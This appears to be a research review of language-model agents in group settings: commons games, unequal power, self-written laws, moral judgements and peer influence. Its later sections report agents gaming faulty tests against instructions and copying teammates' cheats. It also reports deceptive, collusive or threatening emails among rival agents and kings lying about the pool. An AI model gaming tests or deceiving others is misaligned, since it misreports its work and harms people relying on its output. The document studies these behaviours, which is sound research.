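Researchers have mostly used two-player games to train social preferences into language models. A larger group brings discussion, imitation, unequal power and members with other aims. Any of these can change what an agent does without changing its training, so a preference that shows up in tests of one agent may not show up in a group.

### A lake shared by five agents

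The best-known group test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to that limit. The lake collapses if its stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

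If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left to catch. Even selfish agents gain if the fish last, so a group's survival may reflect foresight as much as concern for others.

Most of the models tested in 2024 never kept a resource alive for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs across the lake scenario and two equivalent ones. Poor foresight explains much of the failure. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out what the group could safely take also kept the resource alive longer.

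Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on the question "What if everybody does that?", which raised average survival by about four months. The idea resembles *homo moralis*, who values an action partly by what would happen if everyone took it. But the prompt also stated the catch above which the stock would shrink, a figure that many models had failed to work out. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this line a hint and removes it from its own GovSim tests.

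*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the lake scenario, with three runs per model. With the added line, groups of GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one, and groups of Llama-3-8B lasted 12 instead of two. Groups of Llama-2 still collapsed after a month. An experimenter could separate the effect of the moral question from that of the information by giving some groups only the question and others only the safe catch.

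How a scenario is described also affects how agents behave. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the lake scenario but replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to remove it. Of 11 models tested in both versions, three kept the lake alive in every run, while eight kept the house liveable. A preference over payoffs alone would not produce that difference.

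How long a mixed group lasted depended on its members. Five copies of GPT-4-turbo kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full year, but four copies and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one GPT-4o-mini lasted the full year, partly because the DeepSeek copies caught less when the stock was low. In the original study, adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

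### When one agent has more power

Later models do better when all agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested groups of four agents that share a pool of 120 dollars. The money left in the pool doubles each round, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. In some games, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take up to 30 dollars like everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

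| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 11 models that Borah tested, giving one agent more power reduced the survival rate by 64.9% on average.

A little concern for others would have been enough to preserve the pool. Each agent earns 1 for every 3 dollars it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking 3 dollars therefore raises an agent's own payoff by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and lowers the other three agents' combined payoff by 2.25, so an agent with a prosocial weight above 1/9 would take nothing. The kings that emptied the pool did not act on even that much concern, although copies of the same models had shared the pool well as equals.

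They also served their own interests poorly. If the others take nothing, a king that takes half the pool earns 35 and can do the same in the next round, while a king that takes everything earns 40 once. When Borah asked the six models in the table about such trade-offs directly, they chose the sustainable plan 92% to 96% of the time, but knowing the better plan was evidently not enough to make them follow it. More reasoning may not help, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models sustained cooperation less well than traditional ones in games about contributing to a common fund.

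### Rules the agents write themselves

A group might protect its members by making binding rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which all five agents survived to the end from 52.5% to 75.0%, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

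In the harshest version, the lake could supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. Lawmaking barely helped, and 2.5% of groups avoided starvation. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. When groups started with 100 units in a common treasury, 27.5% avoided starvation and agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. Their concern for one another had not been enough to do this without the spare resources.

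Rehm also held one expulsion law fixed and varied what voters saw. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. In a related test, agents voted on a law that would remove them. Their approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence added to the prompt, such as one about duty to the community or self-interest. A designer who measured agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves with one wording would learn little about what they would do under another.

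### Prompted attitudes in larger groups

Telling agents how they feel about one another has mixed effects. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GovSim groups generally managed the lake better when the prompt said that members liked or trusted one another than when it said the opposite. Whether the friendly prompt worked better than one that didn't mention relationships depended on the model. In another experiment, groups of three agents answered factual questions, read one another's answers and revised their own. Their final answers were usually less accurate when the prompt described all their relationships as positive than when it didn't mention relationships. With positive relationships, some groups also agreed more often but were right less often when they did.

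*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when users can choose their agents' attitudes. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for a "collective" or a "selfish" agent, first in words and then as code. The same request produced different behaviour from different models. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the collective strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated in 68% and 67% of test situations, while those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated in 39%.

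They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table gives the share of users who still had collective agents at the end and, in brackets, the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 40% (65%) | 11% (4%) |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% (57%) | 9% (23%) |
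| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% (91%) | 19% (15%) |

Selfishness is more tempting in larger groups. In the common fund, each contribution doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for other users to copy them. The agents in these simulations saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not reward or punish individuals. Reputation or contracts might change the outcome.

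### Simulations built to resemble people

Some researchers give agents social preferences to make simulated societies more realistic. In *Beyond Self-Interest*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built social value orientation into a system called ASVO. Its agents act out scenes at school, at work and in a family, and each has eight desires, such as comfort. For each agent, a language model estimates how well its own desires and those of the other agents are satisfied. The system averages each set of estimates and converts the ratio of the two averages into an angle, as McKee and colleagues did with rewards.

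Each agent has a personality type, from altruistic to competitive, and each type has a permitted range of angles. The agent looks for the activity that best satisfies its desires while keeping its angle within that range. If the angle leaves the range, the program changes the prompt to steer the agent back.

This limit, like McKee and colleagues' target angle, can count against helping, because an activity that benefits others without making the agent worse off may push the angle out of range. Lin and colleagues report that their agents behaved more naturally and more like people than earlier ones, but this doesn't show that a designer can use the angle to control how a group treats its members or anyone else.

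*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing control, because its experiments changed the rules that applied to the agents. Its simulation, ProSim, links 104 agents with varied backgrounds and traits in a social network. The agents rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle. In each round, they see the latest ratings from some of their neighbours.

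Zhou and colleagues then treated some agents unfairly, either by giving them less recognition for the same effort or by making the same duty more burdensome for them. Agents became less willing to help, and the decline spread through the network. A designer might therefore build the same concern for others into every agent and still lose it by treating a few of them badly. But the agents only stated their intentions, and nobody gained or lost anything as a result, so the experiment does not demonstrate control over real behaviour. Zhou and colleagues compared the agents with 104 people on their initial willingness to help and on punishing unfairness, but not on how the decline spread, so the study does not confirm that it would spread the same way in human groups.

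How closely agents resemble people at the start is also a poor guide to how they behave later. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of 11 models matched people's first-round contributions to a common fund, but that later rounds developed differently. The option to pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared, and contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Fehr and Schmidt argue that one envious punisher can keep a group cooperating, but this assumes that others respond to punishment by contributing, so the argument may fail for these agents.

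### Moral judgements that change in discussion

Groups can also judge differently from their members, even when every member is a copy of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. The models rated how acceptable the harm was on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in pairs or threes.

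All six models found direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, more acceptable when they were in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating for direct harm by about 1.8. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

Human groups show a similar shift because they become more sensitive to consequences. The model groups instead became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people, depending on the model. The loss of sensitivity to rules is the greater concern for a designer who relies on a rule such as "never harm a bystander", because testing a single agent would overestimate how well the rule holds in a group. However, the agents only rated imaginary cases and did not have to act on their ratings.

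### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that groups change what agents do. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

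When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

The label matters because it suggests that cheating is allowed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. But the code also shows agents how to cheat, which may be why rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too.

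A cheat can also spread without any label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that situation.

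The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and no agent cheated on the second problem in the large networks. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from what an agent has just read, which a designer can control more easily than a lasting change in the model.

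Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Exposure to cheating does not lead every model to cheat, and testing models individually is not enough to identify those that will.

Bad conduct may also spread between rivals. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran competing vending businesses. When an agent received a deceptive, manipulative, collusive or threatening email, the odds that its reply was also one of these were 1.65 times as high, although the data can't establish that the first email caused the second.

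### Helping peers and protecting outsiders

Cheating in Vaid's experiments would hurt outsiders who later relied on the code, but not the cheater's teammates, so caring about teammates would give an agent no reason to stop. Caring about teammates can also create new ways to do harm. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents helping one another can skip the review their designers intended and harm absent parties.

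Suppose a favour lowers an agent's payoff by 1, raises a peer's by 3 and lowers an outsider's by 5. A selfish agent refuses to do it. An agent that gives the peer a weight of 1 and the outsider none values the favour at 3 − 1 = 2 and does it, although the total payoff falls by 3. It would refuse only if it gave the outsider a weight above 2/5. If it gave the peer a weight of only 1/2, it would refuse with any weight above 1/10 on the outsider. An agent that cares more about its peers therefore also has to care more about outsiders to avoid harming them.

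Helpfulness towards peers and safety for outsiders are therefore separate properties that sometimes require opposite behaviour. To protect outsiders, an agent may have to refuse a favour, report a teammate's cheating or contradict an agent it is friendly with. Shen and colleagues' friendly groups were often less accurate on factual questions, which would matter to anyone who relied on their answers.

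Like Cleanup and Harvest, GovSim and Borah's games contain no outsiders, so a high survival rate in them doesn't show whether the agents care about anyone outside their group. An experimenter could add a downstream village that lives on the fish the agents leave, and test whether the agents catch less when the village has more to lose.
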